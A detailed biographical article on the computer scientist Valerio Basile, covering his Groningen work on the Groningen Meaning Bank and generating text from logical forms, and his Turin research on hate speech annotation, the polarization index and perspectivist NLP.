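# Valerio Basile: from computational semantics in Groningen to perspectivist language processing in Turin

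## Education, academic posts and current roles

Valerio Basile is an Italian computer scientist and associate professor at the University of Turin. He works in natural language processing (NLP), which deals with programs that read or produce human language. His doctorate was in computational semantics, which represents the meaning of sentences in a form computers can reason with. In Turin he moved on to hate speech and irony, where readers often disagree about what a text means, and he became one of the main advocates of keeping that disagreement in the data instead of averaging it away.

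The argument matters in practice to people who build or judge AI systems. Developers train many programs on texts that people have labelled by hand, and evaluators use such labels to decide whether a program's answers are right. Large language models (LLMs) have reduced the need for labelled training texts, since they can attempt a task from an instruction alone, but evaluators still need labels to check the answers. In *Mining and Modeling Perspectives in NLP*, the abstract of a seminar talk, Basile (2024) insists that good data remain essential for benchmarking even when a model sees few or no training examples.

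### Annotation, aggregation and the gold standard

Suppose a research team wants a program that recognises hateful tweets. The team shows five people a tweet with a sour joke about immigrants and asks each whether it is hateful. Three say yes and two say no. Labelling texts by hand like this is called annotation, and the five people are annotators. Most training and scoring methods expect one label per text, so the team records the majority label, "hateful". Combining several labels into one is called aggregation. After a few thousand tweets, the team has a gold standard, which is the set of single labels it treats as correct when it trains or scores a system.

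The vote is well justified if the two dissenters made mistakes. If each annotator is independently wrong one time in ten, a majority of five gets the answer wrong less than one time in a hundred. But the dissenters may have read the joke differently because of who they are, and would give the same answer tomorrow. In that case the vote has deleted a point of view, and nobody who downloads the gold standard can tell, because a tweet that split the annotators three to two carries the same label as one that all five found hateful. A program that labels the split tweet "not hateful" gets no credit, although two of the five annotators gave the same answer.

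In the 2024 abstract, Basile objects that most language datasets encode "majority-driven knowledge" and so hide variation that comes from differences in people's backgrounds. Disaggregated data instead keep every annotator's answer. Perspectivism treats some of the disagreement in such data as information about differing points of view, not as error.

*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), a study from outside hate speech research, uses a distinction from a 2021 paper by Basile and colleagues. Weak perspectivism preserves the separate labels, while strong perspectivism also uses the disagreement in training, evaluation and explanation. For the sour joke, a weak perspectivist would publish the five answers, and a strong one would also train a program on them and score it against them.

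### From Bologna to Turin

Basile took both his degrees in computer science at the University of Bologna, where he started in 2003. According to his longer *Curriculum Vitae*, from 2023, he received the master's in March 2010 with full marks and honours. His thesis, supervised by Fabio Tamburini, was on word sense induction. In this task, a program receives many sentences that contain a word such as "bank" and has to work out, without a dictionary, that some concern money and others rivers. Basile used distributional models, which represent a word by the words that tend to occur near it.

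Basile held a research fellowship for most of 2010 at CIRSFID, a Bologna centre whose fields include legal informatics. In January 2011 he moved to the University of Groningen in the Netherlands for a doctorate with Johan Bos, a specialist in computational semantics who was assembling a new team. In his speech at the doctoral defence, Bos (2015) said that Basile's background in computer science had made him an obvious choice. The university's Endowed Chair programme funded the doctorate and the wider Deep Meaning Annotation Project. Basile helped to build a large corpus of texts with their meanings written out in logic, and his thesis, *From Logic to Language*, concerned the reverse step of generating text from such logical forms. He defended it on 10 December 2015.

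While at Groningen, Basile also wrote a 2013 paper with Malvina Nissim on sentiment in Italian tweets, an early sign of his later work. It is listed on *Valerio Basile*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp. His main subject was still formal meaning, and he continued to work on it in both of his next posts.

When he defended his thesis, Basile was already a postdoctoral researcher in the Wimmics team at Inria Sophia Antipolis, part of the French national institute for computing research. He worked on ALOOF (Autonomous Learning of the Meaning of Objects), a project under the European CHIST-ERA programme that aimed to let robots cope with changing surroundings by learning about objects from the Web. A robot that found an unfamiliar object in a kitchen, for example, could look up what it was and where it usually belonged. Jay Young, Basile and three colleagues wrote a 2016 paper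 from this period, "Towards Lifelong Object Learning by Integrating Situated Robot Perception and Semantic Web Mining".

In 2017 he went to Sapienza University in Rome for about half a year to work on Roberto Navigli's MOUSSE project, which the European Research Council funded. MOUSSE aimed at semantic parsing (translating sentences into formal representations of their meaning) in many languages, independently of each language's syntax. Basile and Navigli described it in a two-page 2018 paper, "From MultiJEDI to MOUSSE", along with the earlier project it grew out of.

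The exact dates of these two posts are slightly uncertain. Basile's *Curriculum Vitae*, the shorter of two documents, gives exact days and lists him at Inria from July 2015 to July 2017 and at Sapienza from August 2017. The longer document lists both posts as starting a month later. In both, he left Rome at the end of February 2018.

On 1 April 2018 Basile became a postdoctoral researcher in the computer science department at Turin, where he switched to working on the automatic detection of hate speech on social media. His later experiments on hate speech labels, with Viviana Patti and others, led him to the question of disagreement. On 1 November 2019 the university made him an assistant professor in the fixed-term Italian grade RTD-A.

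Basile was probably promoted to associate professor between late November 2024 and early June 2025. He was still an assistant professor in the biographies for his Cardiff talk of February 2024 and for *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP* (2024), his keynote at a workshop in Bolzano on 26 and 27 November. The biography for *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP* (2025), a talk in Bologna on 6 June 2025, lists him as associate professor. The June limit is firm, but the November one is less certain because the Bolzano biography is almost word for word the same as the Cardiff one and may have been reused without being updated.

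### Funded projects in Turin

Four grants funded much of the Turin work in which Basile has taken part. The longer *Curriculum Vitae* is the source for the first two. For the other two, there are also University of Turin advertisements for a postdoctoral post in POPULUS, which closed in December 2022, and for two posts in HARMONIA in spring 2024.

| Project | Funder | Leader | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
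| IhatePrejudice (April 2018 to March 2019) | Compagnia di San Paolo, a Turin foundation | Cristina Bosco | To study the language of social media about immigrants and other minorities |
| BREAKhateDOWN (from a 2020 funding call) | Compagnia di San Paolo | Valerio Basile | To detect, analyse and explain hate speech |
| POPULUS (hiring for early 2023) | Amazon Alexa and Compagnia di San Paolo | Valerio Basile | To develop perspectivist methods for irony, sarcasm, offensiveness and hate speech |
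| HARMONIA (hiring in 2024) | European Union, through NextGenerationEU and the Italian FAIR project | Viviana Patti | To adapt LLMs so that they support informed and inclusive public decisions |

IhatePrejudice funded Basile's first year in Turin. A fifth project, Contro l'odio ("Against hatred"), began in June 2018 with funding from the Italian Ministry of Labour and Social Policies. Marco Stranisci of the organisation ACMOS led it, and Basile was among the researchers who worked on its tools for detecting hate speech and displaying the results.

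The early projects aimed to detect and explain hate speech. POPULUS, for which Basile led five Turin researchers working with a team from Amazon Alexa, later also studied how readers' reactions differ. HARMONIA applies this idea to city politics. The plan was for citizens of different social and cultural backgrounds to annotate data on social issues, and for researchers to build models that can represent the perspectives of different communities. Patti leads the project, and the 2024 advertisement listed Basile as a contact alongside her.

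Some of this funding may have ended. Basile described himself as the current leader of BREAKhateDOWN in November 2024, but his June 2025 biography does not mention the project. The POPULUS post was for two years from early 2023, and the HARMONIA posts were for 14 months.

### Roles in 2026

As of April 2026, Basile was an associate professor in Turin's Content-Centered Computing group, whose interests range from computational linguistics to multimedia and cognitive science. In *Valerio Basile*, his entry on the group's website, he describes his latest interest as the human factor in computational models of language, for which he develops perspectivist methods and benchmarks. In *Marta Marchiori Manerba*, on the same site, Marchiori Manerba writes that she works under him as a postdoctoral researcher on perspectivist approaches to dialogue modelling. Before that, she did a doctorate at Pisa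 on auditing the fairness of systems, especially those that detect abusive language.

In 2023 Basile was an associate editor of *Language Resources and Evaluation*, a Springer journal on datasets and testing methods for language technology, but there is no later confirmation that he still is. He lists three conference roles for 2025 on his website: senior area chair at COLING, area chair for system demonstrations at EMNLP, and area chair at the European Summer School in Logic, Language and Information, which he had attended as a doctoral student in 2011. Area chairs oversee the reviewing of submissions in one part of a conference. He was also local chair when LREC-COLING, a large conference on language resources, met in Turin in 2024.

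He has also organised workshops on his own subject. He co-edited the proceedings of the fourth NLPerspectives workshop, held in Suzhou in November 2025, which include *Towards a Perspectivist Understanding of Irony through Rhetorical Figures* (2025). He helped to organise a workshop called Identity-Aware AI the same year. He still works on his older interests, and in 2025 he and three Turin colleagues published an Italian corpus for generating text from structured data.

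Basile also contributed to CALAMITA, a benchmark of LLMs in Italian that the Italian Association for Computational Linguistics coordinates. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) reports on 22 challenges with 95 subtasks, the work of more than 80 contributors from 31 institutions. Basile's team contributed a test of irony detection, described in *PERSEID* (Basile, Casola and colleagues, 2024). Valerio Basile was not one of the four chairs, who included Pierpaolo Basile of the University of Bari.

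PERSEID applies the idea in the five-annotator example to 1,000 pairs of a social media post and a reply. On average, five people judged whether each reply was ironic. A model has to predict each annotator's label rather than a majority vote, first from the text alone, then with the annotator's age in the prompt, then with gender, and finally with both. If a model can use this information, its predictions should move closer to that annotator's answers.

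Nissim and colleagues tested four models and scored them by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the ironic and non-ironic classes. Random guessing scores 0.485. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.340 from the text alone because it labelled nearly everything ironic. It matched 98% of the "ironic" labels but only about 10% of the others. Adding age, gender or both left about 98% of its answers unchanged. ANITA, a smaller Llama model adapted to Italian, had the best score from the text alone, 0.545. The extra information changed 8 to 13% of its answers and lowered its score each time, to 0.513 with age and gender together.

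Minerva, a model trained from scratch on equal parts Italian and English, was the partial exception. With the annotator's age and gender in the prompt, its F1 score on the ironic class rose from 0.315 to 0.385, but its score on the non-ironic class fell by about as much, and its macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.529 to 0.525. Knowing an annotator's age and gender was therefore a poor substitute for knowing how that annotator interprets text, at least for these models and without worked examples in the prompt. All four models date from 2024 and are far behind the best of late 2026. CALAMITA accepts new models and tasks on a rolling basis, so researchers can run the same test on newer models.

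## Groningen: an annotated corpus and a program that turns logic into text

The logical forms that Basile's program had to turn into text are formulas, each stating the meaning of a sentence. The summary of his thesis, *From Logic to Language*, has this example:

`forall(x) man(x) implies exists(y) woman(y) and love(x,y)`

That is, for every x, if x is a man, then there is a y such that y is a woman and x loves y. The program should turn this formula into "every man loves a woman". The formula does not specify the order of the words or the "s" on "loves", and its "man" and "love" stand for concepts, which English can often express in more than one way.

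### Meanings in boxes

Basile and Bos wrote meanings as Discourse Representation Structures (DRSs), a notation from a theory that Hans Kamp developed in the 1980s. A DRS is a box with two parts. The top lists the people, things and events that the text is about, known as discourse referents. The bottom lists conditions on them, and a condition can itself contain boxes. The example looks like this:

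```
+-----------------------------------+
|                                   |
+-----------------------------------+
|  +--------+       +------------+  |
|  | x      |       | y          |  |
|  +--------+  =>   +------------+  |
|  | man(x) |       | woman(y)   |  |
|  +--------+       | love(x,y)  |  |
|                   +------------+  |
+-----------------------------------+
```

The outer box introduces no variables. Its only condition is that whenever some x fits the left inner box, some y fits the right one. If all the men love the same woman, y and woman(y) move to the outer box. The English sentence is the same in both cases, but the boxes distinguish its two meanings. A later "she" can refer to the woman if y is in the outer box, but normally not if y is in an inner one.

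In *Towards Generating Text from Discourse Representation Structures* (2011), Basile and Bos gave three reasons for starting from boxes: the notation does not depend on any one language, linguists had already used it to study many phenomena, and theorem provers can draw inferences from it. But a program that learns to generate text needs thousands of texts already paired with their boxes, and the large annotated corpora of the time did not include boxes.

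### The Groningen Meaning Bank

Bos, Basile, Kilian Evang and Noortje Venhuizen set out to build that corpus as part of the Deep Meaning Annotation Project (D-MAP). They first called it SemBank, then the Groningen Meaning Bank (GMB). They used only English texts in the public domain, so that anyone could copy the corpus. Most came from the US government's news service Voice of America, and others from the CIA World Factbook and Aesop's fables.

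Drawing all the boxes by hand would have taken far too long. In his talk *Meaning Banking and Beyond*, Basile (2015) labelled the slide about that method "DO NOT TRY THIS AT HOME". The team instead ran each text through a chain of programs. The first split it into sentences and words. The next marked parts of speech, found names and worked out the grammar of each sentence. Boxer, a program by Bos, then turned the grammar into boxes.

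An early mistake in such a chain affects all the later steps. If a program takes "bit" in "The dog bit John" for a noun, the sentence has no verb and the box has no event. People therefore corrected the small decisions rather than the finished boxes. Basile, Bos and colleagues called each correction a "Bit of Wisdom" in *Developing a large semantically annotated corpus*. Each was a database entry with advice on one point, for instance that a sentence ends at a certain character or that "bit" is a verb here. The software applied the advice straight after the step it concerned, so that all later steps could use the corrected result.

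Linguists made their corrections on the GMB Explorer, a wiki-like website. Other people could contribute by playing Wordrobe, an online game that the team released in September 2012, as Bos (2012) announced in *Linguistic games with a purpose*. The team also planned to use suggestions from other language programs.

These sources could contradict one another, and the corpus had room for only one analysis per text. According to Basile, Bos and colleagues in *A platform for collaborative semantic annotation*, a component called the judge resolved conflicts by letting experts overrule everyone else and, if two experts disagreed, using the later correction. This rule is easy to run, but the fact that a correction came later is no evidence that it is right. The team did treat each Bit of Wisdom as an opinion that could be wrong, and kept the overruled ones in the database, although anyone who used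 only the boxes would not see them.

The first stable release, GMB 1.0, had 1,000 texts with 4,239 sentences and 82,752 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Basile and Bos had announced it for 2011. It was out by 20 January 2012, when Basile (2012) listed it in a talk, *Towards Surface Realisation from Discourse Representation Structures*. By 5 March 2012 the team had collected 70,079 texts with about 31.5 million tokens, but had accepted only 5,200 of the texts for the next stable version.

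Later counts differ. In his October talk *From Semantics to... Semantics*, Basile (2015) gave five releases and 33,106 documents, with 88,058 sentences and 1.63 million tokens. In a November talk, he gave 10,103 accepted documents, averaging 6.3 sentences each. The October figure probably includes a large batch of single sentences, because the 23,003 extra documents would have about one sentence each and the October list of sources includes Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences.

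The 2012 papers list their four authors alphabetically, which makes it hard to tell who did what. The 2017 handbook chapter, *The Groningen Meaning Bank*, doesn't use alphabetical order and lists Basile second, after Bos and ahead of Evang, Venhuizen and Johannes Bjerva. In his speech at the defence, Bos said Basile had a big influence on Wordrobe, which the two had designed with the others early in the project. He also praised the logos Basile drew for the group's software. A congratulatory speech is likely to be favourable, but Bos was specific about these contributions.

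### Wordrobe and the majority

Wordrobe presented players with multiple-choice questions and as few instructions as possible. In the game Senses, a player saw a sentence or two from the corpus with one word highlighted, and chose the definition that fitted. Nobody knew the right answers in advance, so players scored points for agreeing with other players. They could also bet between 10% and 100% of a question's points on their answer. Players therefore had an incentive to guess what most people would say, and those with a defensible minority reading earned fewer points.

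In *Gamification for Word Sense Labeling* (2013), Venhuizen, Basile and colleagues tested the method on 115 questions with exactly six answers each. Four trained annotators first answered the same questions independently. They all agreed on 64% of them, then discussed the rest until they had one answer for each. The researchers compared the players' answers with this gold standard under several rules for accepting an answer. Precision in the table is the share of accepted answers that matched the gold standard. Recall is the share of all 115 questions for which the rule produced a matching answer.

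| Players needed to agree | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| More than for any other answer | 0.880 | 0.834 |
| At least half | 0.882 | 0.782 |
| At least 70% | 0.945 | 0.608 |
| All six | 0.975 | 0.347 |

The strictest rule accepted about 41 answers, and all but one matched the experts' choices. The exception was the word "troops" in a sentence about the last Russian troops leaving in 1994. All six players chose "soldiers collectively", while the experts had settled on "a group of soldiers". Venhuizen and colleagues thought either answer was defensible, and suggested that a gold standard that ranked the possible answers might work better than one that selected a single answer. Basile had therefore co-written a paper that questioned single correct answers years before he worked on hate speech. But the doubt concerned overlapping dictionary definitions, and nobody suggested that the players'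 backgrounds had influenced their answers.

By November 2015, 1,732 players had given 59,413 answers. In a talk that month, Basile described the manually corrected corpus as a "silver standard", though the team had aimed for a gold standard in 2012.

### How the generator works

Machine learning systems do not handle nested structures well, so the first step is to flatten the boxes. Basile and Bos (2013) demonstrate this in *Aligning Formal Meaning Representations with Surface Strings for Wide-coverage Text Generation* with the sentence "A customer did not pay." Its outer box, k1, contains only a negation, which holds a second box, k2, with a customer x1 and an event of paying e1. They label every box and condition, then list the links between them. For example, one link connects k2 to x1, and another connects the concept "customer" to x1. The list is a Discourse Representation Graph (DRG).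 It contains the same information as the boxes, so a program can rebuild them from it.

The second step attaches each word to exactly one link. "Customer" goes on the link between its concept and x1, and "a" on the link that introduces x1. Some words have no obvious place. "Did" adds nothing to the boxes, and "not" belongs to the negation but has to appear next to the verb. For these words, Basile and Bos add extra links to e1 that don't affect the meaning.

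The links around each referent then receive numbers for their order, which gives two short lists:

- x1: a, customer
- e1: x1, did, not, pay, full stop

Replacing x1 in the second list with the first list produces the whole sentence. The same substitution handles clauses within clauses. For "Michelle thinks that Obama smokes", the program completes "Obama smokes" first and then inserts it.

So far the program has only taken a text apart and put it back together, because the words and their order came from the original. To write from a bare graph it has to predict both. For the order, Basile used learning to rank, a technique in which a program sees many lists in the right order and learns to sort new ones. The algorithm was ListNet. As Basile and Mazzei (2018) explain in *The DipInfo-UniTo System for SRST 2018*, where they reused the code from the thesis, ListNet avoids comparing whole orderings.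 Five items can stand in 120 different orders, but ListNet works with only five numbers, the probability of each item coming first. During training it reduces the quantity

L(y, z) = −Σ P_y(j) log P_z(j)

where P_y(j) is the probability that item j comes first according to the correct order y, and P_z(j) is the same probability according to the predicted order z. The sum runs over all the items in the list, and it gets smaller as the prediction approaches the correct order.

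The next task is to choose the words. The GMB takes its concepts from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words with the same meaning into sets. One set contains "loon" and "diver", the American and British names for the same bird. In *lemma disambiguation of WordNet synsets*, a March 2014 message to a mailing list, Basile (2014) asked for earlier work on choosing from such sets, because he had found little. He then developed his own method, Ksel. To choose between "car", "automobile" and "machine", Ksel looks up every meaning of each word and measures how close these meanings are in WordNet to the other concepts in the text. It chooses the word with the highest combined score. Ksel needs no annotated examples, though the thesis also proposed an alternative that learns from the GMB.

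The chosen word must still be inflected, for example from "love" to "loves". Basile trained a model to do this for English, but only as a pilot study.

### Results and Basile's own verdict

*A Lesk-inspired Unsupervised Algorithm for Lexical Choice from WordNet Synsets* tested word choice on the nouns in 1,000 GMB documents. The program was given only the concepts and had to recover the nouns of the original text. Choosing at random from each concept's set of synonyms was right 55.2% of the time, and always choosing the most frequent word was right 74.8% of the time. The paper's algorithm, Ksel, reached 77.6%, only 2.8 percentage points higher. Basile tried 54 combinations of settings, so if this figure is for the best of them, it may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

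The scores for word order come from a shared task (a public competition on common data) that Basile entered in 2018 with his Turin colleague Alessandro Mazzei. The input was grammatical trees with the words shuffled and their endings removed, so the task tested ordering and inflection together. Such trees are closer to finished text than a logical form is. The organisers used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences an output shares with the original sentence. The system scored 23.2 for English, 23.1 for French, 24.6 for Italian and 26.9 for Spanish, and came sixth of eight teams. Its average was only 9.78 because the organisers divided by ten languages and the Turin team had time for four. Over those four, the average is about 24.5.

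ListNet may not have been the best choice either. Mazzei, Cerrato and colleagues, including Basile, compared methods in *Ranking Algorithms for Word Ordering in Surface Realization* (2021), and a pairwise approach, which compares items two at a time, stood out.

In the ten short propositions printed with his thesis, Basile (2015) wrote that it is easy to decide whether a part of the logical form plays a role in the output, but hard to order the parts correctly, especially around events. Events may be harder because they have more parts to order. In the customer sentence, the customer has two words, while the event has its subject, two auxiliary words, the verb and the full stop.

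Another of Basile's propositions was that exact string matching is too strict for scoring, because it counts acceptable sentences as errors. He and Bos had run into this problem in 2013 with the Dutch sentence "Ik heb kaartjes gekocht voor Berlijn" ("I have bought tickets for Berlin"). Their method could only produce "Ik heb kaartjes voor Berlijn gekocht", which they considered arguably more fluent, but it would be marked wrong because it differs from the original. Ksel's share of acceptable nouns is probably also higher than its 77.6% score, since writing "automobile" where the author wrote "car" counts as an error.

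He judged the corpus more generously, calling it large enough to train a generator, which his experiments support. He also wrote that crowdsourcing "ensures that its quality constantly improves over time". This claim about quality is too strong, because when a Wordrobe question had a most popular answer, that answer differed from the experts' in 12% of cases.

Better scores could have shown that the boxes contained enough information to recover the original text, but not that they represented its meaning correctly. Boxer produced the boxes, and people checked only some of the decisions behind them. If Boxer analysed a construction wrongly in the same way every time, the mistake would be in both the training and the test data, and a generator could learn to produce the right sentence from the wrong box.

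### What became of the work

Basile planned to use Boxer and the other Groningen tools in ALOOF, the robot project at Inria. His first pilot was simpler. It was based on the assumption that things often mentioned together in texts belong together, and it produced 53 conclusions about where objects are likely to be from six task descriptions. One conclusion placed forks in the kitchen, but another placed a bathtub in a public toilet.

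Bos continued in Groningen with a new team. *The Parallel Meaning Bank* (Abzianidze, van Noord and colleagues, 2020) describes a successor that extends the approach to languages other than English. It is still semi-automatic, with seven layers of annotation, from splitting up the text to working out which expressions refer to the same thing. In *Thirty Musts for Meaning Banking*, Bos and Abzianidze (2020) looked back on nearly ten years of both projects and concluded that it is easy to invent a complex way of writing meanings but hard to invent a simple one that still captures the nuances.

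Researchers elsewhere took up the problem of turning logic into text and gave more attention to evaluation. At Utrecht, Calò, van der Werf and colleagues (2022) objected that most earlier work had not been soundly evaluated. Their own system, LoLa, uses hand-written rules and simplifies a formula before translating it. In June 2026, Eduardo Calò defended a thesis on the subject, with four chapters about evaluation. In *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, he reports that people judged LoLa's translations effective. But human judgement has limits. When Calò asked annotators to analyse errors in which a generated text departs from its input, their accuracy was low to modest, depending on the kind of data.

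## Turin: experiments on hate speech labels with Patti and Bosco

Basile was working with researchers in Turin four years before he moved there. In 2014 he helped run SENTIPOLC, a shared task on sentiment in Italian tweets. He was still in Groningen at the time, according to the committee list of EVALITA (2014), the evaluation campaign that hosted the task. Teams had to decide whether a tweet expressed an opinion, whether it was positive or negative, and whether it was ironic. *Overview of the Evalita 2014 SENTIment POLarity Classification Task* (Basile and Patti, 2014) reports 35 entries from 11 teams, which made it the campaign's most popular task.

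Viviana Patti and Cristina Bosco are computer scientists at Turin, and the dataset record by Basile, Bolioli and colleagues (2014) lists both among the creators of the SENTIPOLC data. According to TWITA's *SENTIPOLC* page, the tweets came from two collections, TWITA and Senti-TUT. Bosco, Patti and Andrea Bolioli had described Senti-TUT in a 2013 paper on irony. Bosco had experience building annotated corpora, was one of the four scientific coordinators of the 2014 campaign, and later led the IhatePrejudice project. Patti co-wrote most of the hate speech papers described below and supervised a doctoral student with Basile. In 2017 Patti and Bosco helped devise a scheme for annotating hate speech in Italian tweets, and the group later adapted the scheme for English.

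*Overview of the Evalita 2016 SENTIment POLarity Classification Task* (Barbieri, Basile and colleagues, 2016) describes the competition's second edition, and *Sentiment Polarity Classification at EVALITA* (Basile, Novielli and colleagues, 2018) reviews the competition in retrospect. Basile and Patti later cited this review as evidence that annotators agree too little on subjective questions for the usual benchmarks to give stable results, so their doubts about gold standards came partly from running a competition that depended on one.

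### HurtLex and HatEval

Basile's first hate speech projects in Turin used conventional tools, a list of offensive words and a competition with one correct label per tweet. The word list, HurtLex, started from more than 1,000 hurtful Italian words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance. De Mauro sorted them into 17 categories, such as ethnic slurs, animals and words related to crime. In *Hurtlex*, Bassignana, Basile and Patti (2018) used BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary network, to extend the list to 53 languages.

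Many of the words also have harmless meanings. "Finocchio" is Italian for fennel, an insult for a gay man, and the name of a station on the Rome metro. Bassignana and her colleagues therefore had people check each meaning before translation, and dropped those with no offensive use. In a trial with three classes, two experts agreed on 87.6% of 200 meanings. After the team split the "neutral" class in two, another pair of experts agreed on only 61%. Much of their disagreement was about whether a meaning was harmless or could be used as a metaphorical insult.

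A Turin system that used HurtLex, among other resources, came first in both English and Spanish at recognising misogynous tweets in a 2018 competition. But offensive words are an unreliable sign of hate. In a corpus of about 6,000 Italian tweets about immigrants and minorities, "terrorismo" (terrorism) and "ladro" (thief) appeared less often in tweets that were more hateful or aggressive.

HatEval was a shared task that Basile organised with Bosco, Patti and others. In the first part, teams built systems to detect hate speech against immigrants and women in English and Spanish tweets. In the second, the systems had to identify whether the author was aggressive and whether the target was an individual or a group. The dataset card, *HatEval*, lists 19,570 tweets, of which 4,570 were for testing. *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019), the organisers' report, lists 74 teams, with 108 entries for the first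 part and 70 for the second. The system described in *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019) scored about 81% on the training data but only 36% on the official data. It is unclear from this one team's result whether the labels, the choice of tweets or the system itself caused the drop.

### A measure of polarization

Basile and Patti supervised Sohail Akhtar's doctorate. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities* (2021), Akhtar recalls feeling lost at the end of his first year, until Basile helped him turn scattered ideas into a research direction. He set out to learn whether disagreement about hate speech is random or reflects divisions between groups of people.

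Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2019), in *A New Measure of Polarization in the Annotation of Hate Speech*, introduced the polarization index, or P-index, for this purpose. It is high when the members of each group agree with one another but the groups disagree. The calculation starts with the agreement a(G) in a set of votes G, which is the chi-squared statistic of the votes against an even split, divided by the number of votes. For yes-or-no votes this simplifies to

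a(G) = ((yes − no) / (yes + no))²

which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the votes are evenly split. If the annotators form k groups, G₁ to Gₖ, the index for one tweet is

P = (1/k) × [a(G₁) + … + a(Gₖ)] × [1 − a(G)]

The formula multiplies the average agreement within the groups by the disagreement among all the annotators. (A later paper by the same team prints a(G) as 1 minus the chi-squared term, but its worked examples come out right only without the subtraction.)

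Suppose six people judge a tweet. All three members of group A find it hateful, but only one member of group B does. Agreement is 1 in group A, (1/3)² = 0.11 in group B and (2/6)² = 0.11 overall. The index is therefore ½ × 1.11 × 0.89 = 0.49. Other votes give these values:

| Group A | Group B | P-index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | 3 no | 1 |
| 3 yes | 1 yes, 2 no | 0.49 |
| 3 yes | 2 yes, 1 no | 0.31 |
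| 2 yes, 1 no | 1 yes, 2 no | 0.11 |
| 3 yes | 3 yes | 0 |

A vote can be tied at three against three because the two groups vote unanimously against each other or because each group is divided. A simple count cannot distinguish these cases, but the index is 1 in the first and 0.11 in the second. With so few annotators, though, the index is also sensitive to single votes. One dissenter on an otherwise unanimous tweet raises it from 0 to 0.31, even if that person clicked the wrong button.

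When nothing is known about the annotators, the team tries every way of dividing them in two and keeps the division with the highest average index. This search always produces two groups, whether or not the annotators have anything in common.

In 2019 the team still treated polarized tweets as an obstacle to learning. They deleted the most polarized tweets from the training data and duplicated the others, making more copies of the less polarized ones. A simple classifier then generally did better at recognising sexist, racist and homophobic tweets. A year later they tried to learn from both sides of the disagreement instead.

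### One model for each group

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, used the index to divide the annotators of three datasets into two groups. They took a majority vote within each group and trained a separate version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on each set of labels. They then combined the two models into an "inclusive" model, which labels a tweet hateful if either group's model does. They compared these models with a baseline trained on the majority vote of all annotators, and tested every model on the same tweets.

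The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class, averaged over five runs. F1 combines precision, which falls with false alarms, and recall, which falls with misses.

| Dataset | Hateful tweets | Baseline | Group 1 | Group 2 | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism (English) | 810 of 6,361 | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.778 |
| Racism (English) | 100 of 6,361 | 0.312 | 0.488 | 0.419 | 0.542 |
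| Homophobia (Italian) | 224 of 1,859 | 0.273 | 0.355 | 0.262 | 0.367 |

The inclusive model beat the baseline on all three datasets by flagging more tweets, which its either-or rule makes inevitable. On sexism, recall rose from 0.711 to 0.939 while precision fell from 0.812 to 0.665. Making the baseline flag more tweets would also have raised recall and lowered precision, and the team did not test whether that would have worked as well. The largest gain was on racism, but the test set, a fifth of the tweets, contained only about 20 racist ones. The baseline found about four of them and the inclusive model about twelve.

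The team assumed that the people in each group had similar backgrounds because they voted alike, but it had no personal information to check this.

### The Brexit tweets

In *Whose Opinions Matter?* (2021), Akhtar, Basile and Patti therefore chose annotators whose backgrounds they knew. They started from about five million tweets with the hashtag #Brexit, posted between 22 and 30 June 2016, around the referendum. They filtered these for words about immigration and Islam, including slurs, and picked 1,120 at random. Six volunteers labelled every tweet for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotypes, using a translation of the Italian guidelines.

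Three of the volunteers, the Target group, were students of Muslim background who were first- or second-generation immigrants to the UK and Europe. The other three, the Control group, were researchers of Western background with experience of linguistic annotation. The groups differed in both training and background, and either could have affected their answers.

The groups did differ on hate speech. Akhtar and his supervisors measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.58 within the Target group and 0.43 within the Control group, but only 0.35 among all six people. For pairs with one person from each group, it was between 0.20 and 0.28.

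The two groups split completely on 62 tweets, and each time all the Target members found the tweet hateful and no Control members did. One of these tweets described a refugee as a murderer, rapist and terrorist. The nearest case in the other direction was a joke about boosting British exports by deporting the politician Anna Soubry, which two Control members and no Target members found hateful. All six annotators agreed on 69% of the tweets, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), but nearly always that the tweet was not hateful. They agreed that a tweet was hateful only 13 times.

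The complete splits on offensiveness were similarly one-sided, with the Target group giving the positive label in 49 of 50. It did so in only 9 of 12 for aggressiveness and 7 of 12 for stereotypes.

The dataset also made it possible to check the index. For hate speech, the real grouping had an average P-index of 0.14, while the best of the other divisions reached 0.09. The real grouping also came first for aggressiveness and offensiveness, but not for stereotypes. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the search can recover real backgrounds, because six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, and the real grouping would come first in a given category one time in ten by chance.

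The team then trained models as before, with 85% of the tweets for training and 15% for testing. These F1 scores are averages over the positive and negative classes:

| Label | Baseline | Control | Target | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.684 | 0.514 | 0.736 | 0.730 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.686 | 0.679 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Offensiveness | 0.720 | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.793 |
| Stereotype | 0.541 | 0.514 | 0.640 | 0.649 |

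The Target model beat the baseline on all four labels, but the Control model did so only on offensiveness. The paper says the Control model did better than the Target model on stereotypes, but the scores it reports contradict this.

For hate speech, the counts can be worked out from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The test set had 168 tweets, 18 of them hateful. The baseline found 11 of the 18 and wrongly flagged 19 other tweets. The Target model found 17 and wrongly flagged 25, while the Control model found one and wrongly flagged three. The inclusive model found 17 and wrongly flagged 26, so including the Control group's view did not help here.

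The Target model's advantage over the baseline is thus only six tweets. It may have learned more just because the Target group's labels gave it more examples of hate. How the team settled tied votes could also matter, because the combined gold standard has only 106 hateful tweets and the 62 complete splits were all ties. If ties counted as hateful, the test labels leaned towards the Target group's view.

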